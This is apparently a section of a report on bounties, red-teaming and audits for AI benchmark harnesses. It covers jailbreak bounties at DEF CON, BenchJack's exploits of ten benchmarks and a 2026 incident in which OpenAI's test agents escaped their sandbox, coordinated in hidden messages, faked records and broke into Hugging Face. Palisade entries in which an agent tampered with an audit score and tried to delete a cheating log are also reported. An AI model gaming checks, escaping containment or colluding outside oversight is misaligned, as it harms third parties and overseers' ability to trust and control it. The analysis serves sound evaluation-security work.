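If about 26% of the final 2,500 questions were faulty, the bounty left roughly 650 faulty questions in place. To catch at least half of the faults, it would have had to remove at least as many as it left. That seems unlikely because the set shrank by 200, but some questions were replaced, so we can't be sure.

Too few qualified people probably looked at each question. An expert in pharmacy rules has no advantage on questions about insects, so only a small part of the crowd was suited to check each question, for at most seven weeks and an unknown reward. This would be less of a problem for a bounty on a shared grader, because every hunter would be looking for flaws in the same code.

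For questions, it may be better to pay people to check every one. If two experts each spent an hour on all 2,500 questions at $100 an hour, the work would cost $500,000, as much as the organisers spent on prizes for writing them. The organisers could have saved money by starting with the questions on which models confidently disagreed with the official answer. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later corrected, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in an answer that the exam marked wrong. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 63 with the original wording and answers and 28 with the corrected ones.

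The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A smaller set is easier to check thoroughly, and nobody has to work out the right answer to a dropped question.

### Attacking a model's documentation

At Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers offered money for something closer to a failed evaluation. The targets were OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

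Participants earned a bounty by showing that the model card was wrong or incomplete. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The organisers had deliberately made this card too ambitious. One of the winners, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

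One harmful answer doesn't refute that claim, because the card already allows for one in twenty. Four harmful answers to 20 randomly chosen questions would be serious evidence, since a model that met the claim would do that badly less than 2% of the time. But hackers don't choose questions at random, and one who tried 400 and submitted only the worst 20 could make a model that met the claim appear to fail it. The event's software therefore recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the model's harmless answers.

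Most participants were used to looking for security holes, where one working attack is proof, and they submitted single prompts that had produced something harmful. After half a day of judging, the organisers changed the rules. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that the reward for showing that the card needed to change would rise tenfold, to $500, and that a new lower tier would pay $50 for a single prompt that violated the card. The judges reassessed all the reports under the new rules and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

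The $50 tier then brought in a flood of jailbreaks. AI Village pointed out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a person needs only about 100 guesses to find a failure. Hunters could mass-produce them, and 200 would have used up the prize fund. From the second day, the judges paid for jailbreaks only if they showed a general weakness worth $500.

Still, McGregor and colleagues thought the small payments had been worth making. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them, and again when they stopped paying $50 for them. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general failures. He then earned two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50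 payments.

### Why every report needed a review

McGregor and colleagues compare judging the reports to doing 200 miniature peer reviews. For each report, a judge had to decide whether the alleged flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and read a report in full only if it passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed another example of a known weakness.

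The remaining reports could still be hard to judge. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's intentions or on local law and custom. The judges needed help from legal experts and had to look up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. When they spot-checked the data, they found several reports whose arguments did not match it. They began requiring reports in English after struggling to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

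The CSET author's winning report shows how much work a good submission took. The card did not mention legal advice, so the author asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". The model summarised the bill as though it were real. The author wrote eight such prompts, measured how often each worked and sent in a report. The judges liked it but asked for 20 different prompts, so the author wrote 12 more. The Allen Institute then changed the card to warn that the model could not replace professional advice.

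This checking probably cost more than the bounties. If each report took an hour on average and a judge's time was worth $75 an hour, the judging would have cost $15,000, about twice what the participants received. That estimate leaves out the three months of preparation, the help desk for participants and the staff of the companies that supplied the software.

The judges also found a mistake that nobody had reported. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system was supposed to refuse, but it instead passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, so many reports reflected how the organisers had connected the two models as much as any weakness in either model. Participants could not see this part of the system. If they had, one of them might have reported the mistake early, and the judges could have fixed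 it before reading dozens of reports that resulted from it.

Generative Red Team 2 paid people to find claims that the evidence did not support. Harness faults eventually lead to such claims, but it did not pay for any of the three kinds of harness fault themselves. Reports of scoring faults may often be easier to judge. If the grader is a script, a hunter needs only one example of a submission that passes without doing the task. If the grader is another AI model, a single undeserved pass could be one of the mistakes its owner already expects, so the hunter would have to show that the trick works much more often than the expected error rate.

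### The Misalignment Bounty

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, avoided some of these arguments by asking for submissions that its staff could run. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025 and paid for examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. Each contestant sent a prompt, a description and a container, which is a package of the files and software needed to recreate an environment on another computer. Staff ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each container. Another AI model searched the logs for real misbehaviour, and people then reviewed all the examples and chose the winners.

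The competition received 295 entries and rewarded nine, or about 3%. One entry earned $1,000, three earned $500 and five earned $250, for a total of $3,750. Palisade paid less than $13 per entry received, so a modest prize can evidently attract a lot of work, though somebody has to sort through it.

Palisade judged entries on eight criteria. It wanted scenarios that were plausible, new, easy to explain, within the abilities of current or near-future AI, and clearly threatening to a non-expert. The misbehaviour had to cause real harm or break an ethical rule, and it had to arise without a contrived prompt. The eighth criterion was "viral potential", because the aim was to raise public awareness. A harness bounty would need different criteria, since a dull flaw in a widely used grader could matter more than a dramatic one in a single task.

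Two of the winning entries involved cheating on a task. In one, the agent had to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to solve it. The puzzle software detected and recorded the cheating, and the agent tried to delete the record. In the other, a company's audit tool had a bug that made it report no suspicious transactions, but a checking script would pass the audit only if it found several. The agent loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction and typed the number it needed into the report, which passed with a score of 100. The agent later fixed the bug but never restored the definition.

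The audit entry contains both an item fault, since an honest run of the tool could not pass, and a scoring fault, since the script accepted an edited number. But the contestant had built the environment, and Palisade was paying for what the model did in it, not for faults found in a harness that a company relies on. Contestants could also keep adjusting an entry until the agent misbehaved, and Palisade did not test how much the exact wording mattered, so the entries show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

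The container is the most useful part for a harness bounty. A hunter could submit a package that runs against a copy of the harness and produces an undeserved pass, and the company could confirm the result in minutes. Requiring the package would also screen out reports of imaginary flaws, as the flag does in Google's KVM bounty. The company would still need people to decide whether the pass was undeserved and how much the flaw mattered.

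### Paying for the search

A programme at the University of Bern called ERROR pays people to look for mistakes as well as for the mistakes they find, while bounties normally pay only for finds. Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads it, argues that science relies too much on finding mistakes by accident. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* is a 2010 economics paper that influenced European governments' spending cuts. Three years later, a graduate student trying to reproduce its results for a class found that a key calculation had left out five of the 20 countries it should have included.

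ERROR selects influential papers, mainly in psychology, and hires a specialist to check each one's data, code, statistics and references. The reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,160), plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme has a budget of 250,000 francs and runs from February 2024 to January 2028. Its target is 100 papers. Excluding bonuses, payments to reviewers and authors for that many papers would total at most 150,000 francs, which leaves an average of 1,000 francs per paper for bonuses and all other expenses.

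Paying for the search makes a clean result easier to interpret. In the earlier example of a harness that may have one serious flaw, a $20,000 bounty attracted ten hunters and cost the company about $10,700 on average. The company could instead pay ten reviewers $1,000 each and get the same 89% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The cost is similar, but the company would know that ten people had searched, rather than having to guess as it does with a bounty. But a reviewer who gets paid either way has less reason to look hard, which is presumably why ERROR adds a bonus.

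A careful paid review can still miss errors. ERROR's first review, published in May 2024, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel then used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one undiscovered error.

The programme has moved much more slowly than planned. Elson wrote in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that it had published four reviews by July 2025, one of which found a major error that affected a core conclusion. A steady pace towards 100 reviews would have produced about 35 by then. Suitable reviewers are scarce because they must have considerable technical skill and no ties to the authors. Many are early in their careers and may not want to embarrass senior colleagues.

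Permission is an even bigger obstacle. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, partly because they often hold the only copy of the data. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers and received permission to review 17. Some of the other authors had lost their data or could not legally share it, and many never replied.

In a recent talk abstract, *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say the programme mainly aims to estimate how common errors are and to compare the cost of finding them with the cost of leaving them in place. Authors who agree to a review probably have better records and more confidence in their work than those who refuse, so the programme is likely to underestimate the error rate in psychology as a whole. A company that chose which of its evaluations outsiders could examine would create the same bias.

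Readers of Gelman's blog raised a version of Ozment's worry about planted bugs, asking whether an author could insert a mistake and split the reward with a friend who reported it. Elson replied that this would be a poor investment, since the paper would first have to become influential and the reward is only a few thousand francs. ERROR also doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Planting a mistake would be more tempting in a harness bounty, where nobody would have to wait years for the reward.

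## Experiments that attacked benchmarks on purpose

Researchers have attacked evaluation harnesses without being offered a bounty. The most detailed results come from Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who used an automated tool called BenchJack to produce a working exploit for each of ten benchmarks. They then had the benchmarks repaired and attacked them again. The second attack matters most for bounties, because a company that pays for an exploit needs to know whether fixing it makes the benchmark more secure.

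### How BenchJack works

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in these experiments) through a three-stage audit. In the reconnaissance stage, the agent finds the code that starts a run and the code that assigns scores, lists every task, and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where the grader takes in something the model under test could have produced or changed. For example, the model could have changed a log of test results if the harness writes it on the machine where the model has been working.

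In the next step, the flaw scan, the agent checks the harness for eight known classes of flaw and records the location and severity of each suspected flaw and the tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help by quickly finding dangerous commands, but they often miss logic errors, such as a check that a programmer wrote and then forgot to use.

In the last stage, the agent builds an exploit and runs it. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent and a harness that hasn't been modified beforehand. It can use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. The agent then rereads the exploit, corrects anything that breaks these rules and counts only the tasks on which the exploit worked.

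Wang and colleagues carry out attacks because a score is easier to verify than a suspected flaw. If a program gets 100% without doing any of the work, that shows that the flaw is real.

### Eight classes of flaw

The eight classes come from a review of reward hacks that other people had already reported.

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model and the grader share a machine, or even a running program |
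| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference answers, on its own disk or online |
| Untrusted code in the grader | The grader runs text from the model as if it were part of its own program |
| Prompt injection | The grader is an AI model, and the answer it marks can contain instructions to it |
| Weak matching | The grader accepts an answer that contains the right words, whatever else it contains |
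| Logic gaps | Part of the scoring code gives credit without a real check |
| Trusted output | The grader relies on a report that the model could have written or changed |
| Excessive permissions | The model has network access or administrator rights that the task does not require |

Most of these eight classes lead to scoring faults. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they can turn a scoring fault into a containment fault. In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, a grader flaw combined with unnecessary permissions could have given a model control of the computer running the test. None of the classes covers item faults such as ambiguous questions, so a benchmark could be free of all eight and still reject correct answers.

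Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who design benchmarks. Many take little effort to answer. For one item, designers run an agent that submits nothing, and any task that gives it points is faulty. This check would have caught the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks. Another item is meant to stop designers from leaving crashed tasks out of the total, since a model could then raise its percentage by crashing on the hard ones. For the last group of questions, designers attack the whole harness before they release it.

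### Near-perfect scores for no work

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. It passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all 731 in SWE-Bench Pro and all 812 in WebArena, a test of using websites. It passed only a third of the tasks in AgentBench, because its exploit worked on just one of the several kinds of task. The exploits prove that the main flaws are real, but BenchJack did not build one for each of the 219.

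Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has 20 flaws that each affect a different task, and one flaw that affects every task. Fixing the 20 would leave a cheating model's score at 100%, while fixing only the benchmark-wide flaw would cut the score to 4%. If a bounty paid the same amount for every flaw, nearly all the money could go to flaws that have little effect on how trustworthy the score is.

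An exploit's score is also only a lower bound on how breakable a benchmark is. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the same group's exploit agent had scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. In the May paper, BenchJack passed all 369 OSWorld tasks. The attack had probably improved, since the benchmark was unlikely to have become weaker.

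### Patching and attacking again

For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave the exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent and told it to repair the harness. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then audited the repaired versions for new exploits.

| Benchmark | Tasks broken at first | Tasks broken after one round of patches | Main weakness left |
|---|---|---|---|
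| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Weak check on tasks that are meant to be impossible |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still run in the model's sandbox |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% | The grader relies on logs that a submission can influence |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | The model's code runs inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | The grader relies on logs that a submission can influence |
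| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | The model and the grader share a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | The model has administrator rights where the grader runs |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | The answers can be worked out from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | The model and the grader share a sandbox |

The share of tasks that could be broken fell by more than half in only the first four benchmarks. A company that had bought the ten original exploits through a bounty, and closed each report once the exploit stopped working, would have recorded ten successful repairs. But an attacker could still have broken more than two-thirds of the tasks in six of the benchmarks.

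Within three rounds of patching and attacking, the breakable share fell below 10% on all four benchmarks that had improved, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. It may therefore be worth paying for several rounds of attack on a harness with a sound basic design. A bounty that closes after the first repairs would miss most of this benefit.

An average can also hide where the remaining risk is. After the first round, the new exploits for SWE-Bench Pro broke 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) but none of the 465 tasks in other programming languages. A company that looked only at the overall figure of 23% might not realise that most of its Python results were still open to cheating.

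Wang and colleagues describe their pairing of one attacking agent with one repairing agent as simple, and they expect that better defences are possible. Engineers with time to rebuild a harness might have done much better than the repairing agent. The results are therefore more relevant to a company that quickly fixes only the reported problem than to one that rebuilds its harness.

### When the model and the grader share a machine

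Patches tended to work if the grader got its information from a part of the system that the model could not control. This was the best predictor of whether a patch held.

In FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding projects, the model works in a sandbox with administrator rights, and the grader later runs in the same sandbox. The grader needs the sandbox's programs to run the tests and its files to store the results, and the model could have altered any of them in advance. A patch can add another check, but the model can interfere with that too, because the new check runs in the same sandbox and depends on the same programs.

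The repair to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, failed in a similar way. The repairing agent made the harness wrap the test results in a secret code so that a model could not insert forged results from outside. But the model could still replace the software that produced the results, and so forge them before they were wrapped.

The remedy is to copy the model's work to a machine the model has never touched and grade it there with fresh copies of the tests. SWE-Bench Pro improved much more than SWE-bench Verified because its patches partly separated grading from the model. They moved the software that interprets the results outside the model's container, stopped submissions from changing the main working files, and cut off network access.

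A clean machine does not completely solve the problem for coding tests, because the tests have to run the submitted code, which can still affect the logs. This weakness remained in SWE-Bench Pro. A safer design could run the submission on one machine, send it inputs, and compare its outputs with the expected ones on another. But this would be harder for tests that examine a program's internal parts.

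MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the supposedly private answers can be worked out from data that anyone can download. After the repairing agent removed the private answer files from the model's container, BenchJack still got top marks on 74 of the 75 competitions. Moving the grader would not help either, because the benchmark needs test data that nobody has published.

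Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, told Buntz that traditional software development had an explicit system design stage, which many agent benchmarks leave out. If a company already knows its harness has a design flaw, a bounty is a poor use of money, because hunters can keep finding new ways around each patch and the company has to pay for every one. It should redesign the harness first and offer the bounty on the new version.

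### Testing one defence at a time

BenchJack's patches changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two defences separately and together. The agents had to improve machine-learning models that predicted credit risk, recognised images or classified the sentiment of text. An agent could cheat by changing the code that measured the model's accuracy or by using the test data during training. One defence measured accuracy with a clean copy of the evaluation code that the agent couldn't reach. The other blocked access to the test data during training.

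Scripted attacks succeeded through both routes in every run when neither defence was in place. Each defence alone blocked every attack through one route but had no effect on the other, so the attacker still succeeded every time. With both defences, the attacker failed in all 120 runs with each of the two language models. Someone who looked only at the attacker's success rate would have thought the first defence added was worthless.

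This small example shows how the Gordon–Loeb ceiling of 37% could fail, because nearly all the risk remains until the last route is closed. It also shows why a bounty should not judge a repair only by whether the overall score can still be faked.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran ordinary agents told only to improve the result. These agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs and never read the test data during training. The 50% rate is not a reliable guide to current models, because both language models were small and any change to the evaluation code counted as an attempt, whatever the reason. The rate was also exactly half for both models, and each was run equally often with two agent designs, so one design may have tried to change the code in every run and the other in none.

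Keeping the evaluation code out of reach increased the ordinary agents' median running time by 25% to 31%. If costs rose by the same percentage, protecting the leaderboard that cost $40,000 to run would add at most $12,400. The real increase would probably be smaller, because much of an evaluation's cost comes from running the model being tested, and some of the extra checks don't need it.

Other researchers have planted loopholes in text-based games and automatically recorded whether models used them. The designers know what counts as cheating, so they don't have to infer it from a transcript. These experiments measure how often a model uses a loophole, while BenchJack looks for loopholes that already exist. A company needs both kinds of information to estimate its likely loss. But planted loopholes may be easier to notice than accidental ones, in which case the games would exaggerate the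 risk.

### Audits that read the tasks

Other audits examine the tasks without attacking the harness, and they tend to find different faults. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked any problem they found. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

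With a few other problems, this came to about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. Three experts had independently reviewed each of these tasks before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so its audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work, but not to finding undeserved passes. BenchJack looked for undeserved passes and found a way to pass all 500 tasks. Neither audit would have been enough for a company to know what a score on this benchmark meant.

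Even when the grader has no flaw, a model can pass a task undeservedly because it saw the task or its solution in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All the models could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

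A benchmark can be easy to cheat and still score honest work too low. BenchJack passed OSWorld without doing any work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post that promotes a checklist for agent tests, reports that OSWorld also underestimated agents by 28 percentage points because some of its checks relied on outdated versions of websites.

Tests that check too little are a more ordinary source of undeserved passes. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, more engineers chose this as the main problem than any other in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The agents were weakest at spotting this kind of fault.

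The widest audit so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), also used AI. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety and alignment, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the problems in the safety tests concerned the grading, which often depends on another AI model or a complicated rubric.

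These rates include false alarms. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73%. If that share held for all the major findings, about 19% of all tasks and 31% of safety tasks would have a major problem, not counting any that the tool missed. The sample came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so these figures are rough. Even so, safety tests seem less reliable than coding tests, although a wrong result on a safety test can do more harm.

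### What an audit costs

No one has published the cost of BenchJack's audits, though Wang and colleagues say they can be costly for large benchmarks and expensive agents. Auditing a benchmark only by reading its tasks is cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models each examine 50 bioinformatics tasks, which cost $14.38 in total and took less than 12 minutes. At the same rate, auditing 500 tasks would cost about $144.

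People still have to check the models' findings. The five models produced 383, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Checking all those that did not match a fault experts already knew about took less than an hour.

OpenAI has not published the hours or cost of its human reviews, but the number of reviews allows a rough estimate if we assume each engineer spent an hour on each task at $100 an hour.

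| Audit | Work | Assumed cost | Faults found | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 828 reviews by engineers | $82,800 | 82 tasks | About $1,010 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,430 reviews by engineers | $143,000 | 249 tasks | About $570 |
| 50 bioinformatics tasks | Five AI models and one hour of checking | $114 | 20 known faults | About $6 |

This comparison understates the cost of the AI audit. The people who checked the findings had built the tool, so they could probably work faster than an outsider. Experts had already found the 20 faults, which made it easy to recognise them in the models' reports. The figures also leave out the cost of repairs. But even if the true cost per fault were ten times as high, the AI audit would still be much cheaper.

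BenchJack must cost more than this because it has to build and run an exploit. If each audit cost $5,000, the ten audits would cost $50,000, or about $230 per reported flaw. The average reward in Chrome's early bounty was about $1,160. A company could afford to repeat such an audit after every major change to its harness.

### Can be cheated, or was cheated?

An exploit that scores 100% shows how much cheating could raise a score, but not how much of any published score came from cheating. Wang and colleagues did not show that leading models use these exploits in normal tests, and they acknowledge that some of them would be hard for a model to devise.

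Although models could cheat on every SWE-bench task, cheating raised one published score by only about five points. The developers of a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. The corrected score was still 76.2%, presumably because the model could have solved many of those tasks without copying.

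Even a modest distortion can change a ranking. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in Artificial Analysis's coding index when the company replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Some of its rivals may have gained from copied solutions, but the two tests also differ in other ways, so the whole change can't be attributed to cheating.

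A failed attack is hard to interpret too. After three rounds of attacks and repairs, BenchJack could no longer break WebArena or OSWorld, but Claude Code had done both the attacking and the repairing. If Claude Code tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, it could have missed that flaw in both roles and left it in place.

The bioinformatics audit gives some evidence that AI models tend to miss the same faults. Experts had found 24 faults in the tasks. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and the five models together identified 20. If the models' misses had been independent, all five together should have missed only about one fault, but they missed four. The sample is small, and at least one model came close to identifying three of those four. Still, using several models seems to help less than their individual results would suggest.

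People also have blind spots. All five models noticed that one official solution left out two samples and that the person or model attempting the task was not told this. The expert reviewers had not flagged it. Tu and colleagues suggest that specialists can overlook such choices because they already know the reasons for them. A company that has used one AI model to find and repair flaws in its harness should therefore have the repaired version checked by a different model and by people who did not help build it.

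## Evaluations that failed in use

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Faults in the test items, scoring and containment all contributed, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May.

The ExploitGym test gives a model a program with a known security flaw. The model must exploit the flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure everything the models could do. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

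The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and never meant to release it.

### Six weeks of warnings

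| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym |
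| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own test with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

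The first break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days after agents first got online through Artifactory. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and explore the network, but advised that the run could continue. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the messages or did not understand their importance. They treated the crash as a security problem in Artifactory, repaired the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog. Agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online.

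OpenAI was in effect following Böhme and Moore's strategy of fixing holes only after an attack. But it had not understood the whole attack, and the next escape came only one day after it restarted the tests.

OpenAI also learned of the break-in after Hugging Face, the victim, did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

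### Who paid for it

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for many of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had found no tampering with public models and datasets. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* reported that the only customer material the agents reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets.

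Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to rebuild servers and replace credentials. They also hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. They tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers.

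OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. One agent took over a test system that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal said nobody had compromised its own platform.

On 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, although OpenAI says its customers' data was never affected. The company shut down ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the cluster and locked away the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

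Nobody has published the incident's total cost, so the loss figure in the Gordon–Loeb model is still missing. The outside investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits, nearly half of the $900,000 budget in the earlier example. Hugging Face had no control over how carefully OpenAI built its sandbox, but still had to pay for its own clean-up.

### The tasks nobody had solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

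Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. A program can have a real flaw that nobody can use to break in, and such flaws are often hard to identify in advance. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent given one of these programs cannot succeed honestly, but the agents rarely gave up. They looked for other ways to score, which led them to Artifactory and then to one another.

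If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, that is 269 to 359 tasks, well above the 198 that OpenAI's models had not passed. Either the estimate is too high, or the models had already passed at least 71 impossible tasks in some other way. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the model had obtained it.

This scoring fault made the attack pointless. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But the paper introducing ExploitGym describes a second check on whether the model used the intended flaw. Some agents had read the paper, assumed that OpenAI had included this check, and spent days trying to find out how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think this was the main reason for attacking Hugging Face,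 where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions.

The 93% figure does not prove that impossible tasks caused the escape. Unsolved tasks are also the hardest, so agents work on them for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchange of messages. Nobody has reported rerunning the test without the 198 tasks to see whether the agents still escape.

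Other evidence points the same way, though. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May could not complete its task because its instructions depended on files it could not open. Anthropic later built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

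Faults in training tasks may have a similar effect on later tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. During a review in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its own environments for cheating, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms.

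### What six days on site could establish

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment beyond computing credits.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents active in the exchange during the attack, over 90% soon took part. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better ones.

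In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined anyway, though a few refused. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

The visits were originally meant to last two days. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then estimated how much they might have missed, which few investigations of this kind can do, by tracing 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind more than 95% of the relevant messages.

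The investigators' conclusions have other limits. The agreement excluded the events in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs, so nobody outside the company has published a check of those parts of its account. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They also had too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

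### What other laboratories found

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that, in six of 141,006 runs, Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had run the test environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

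In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

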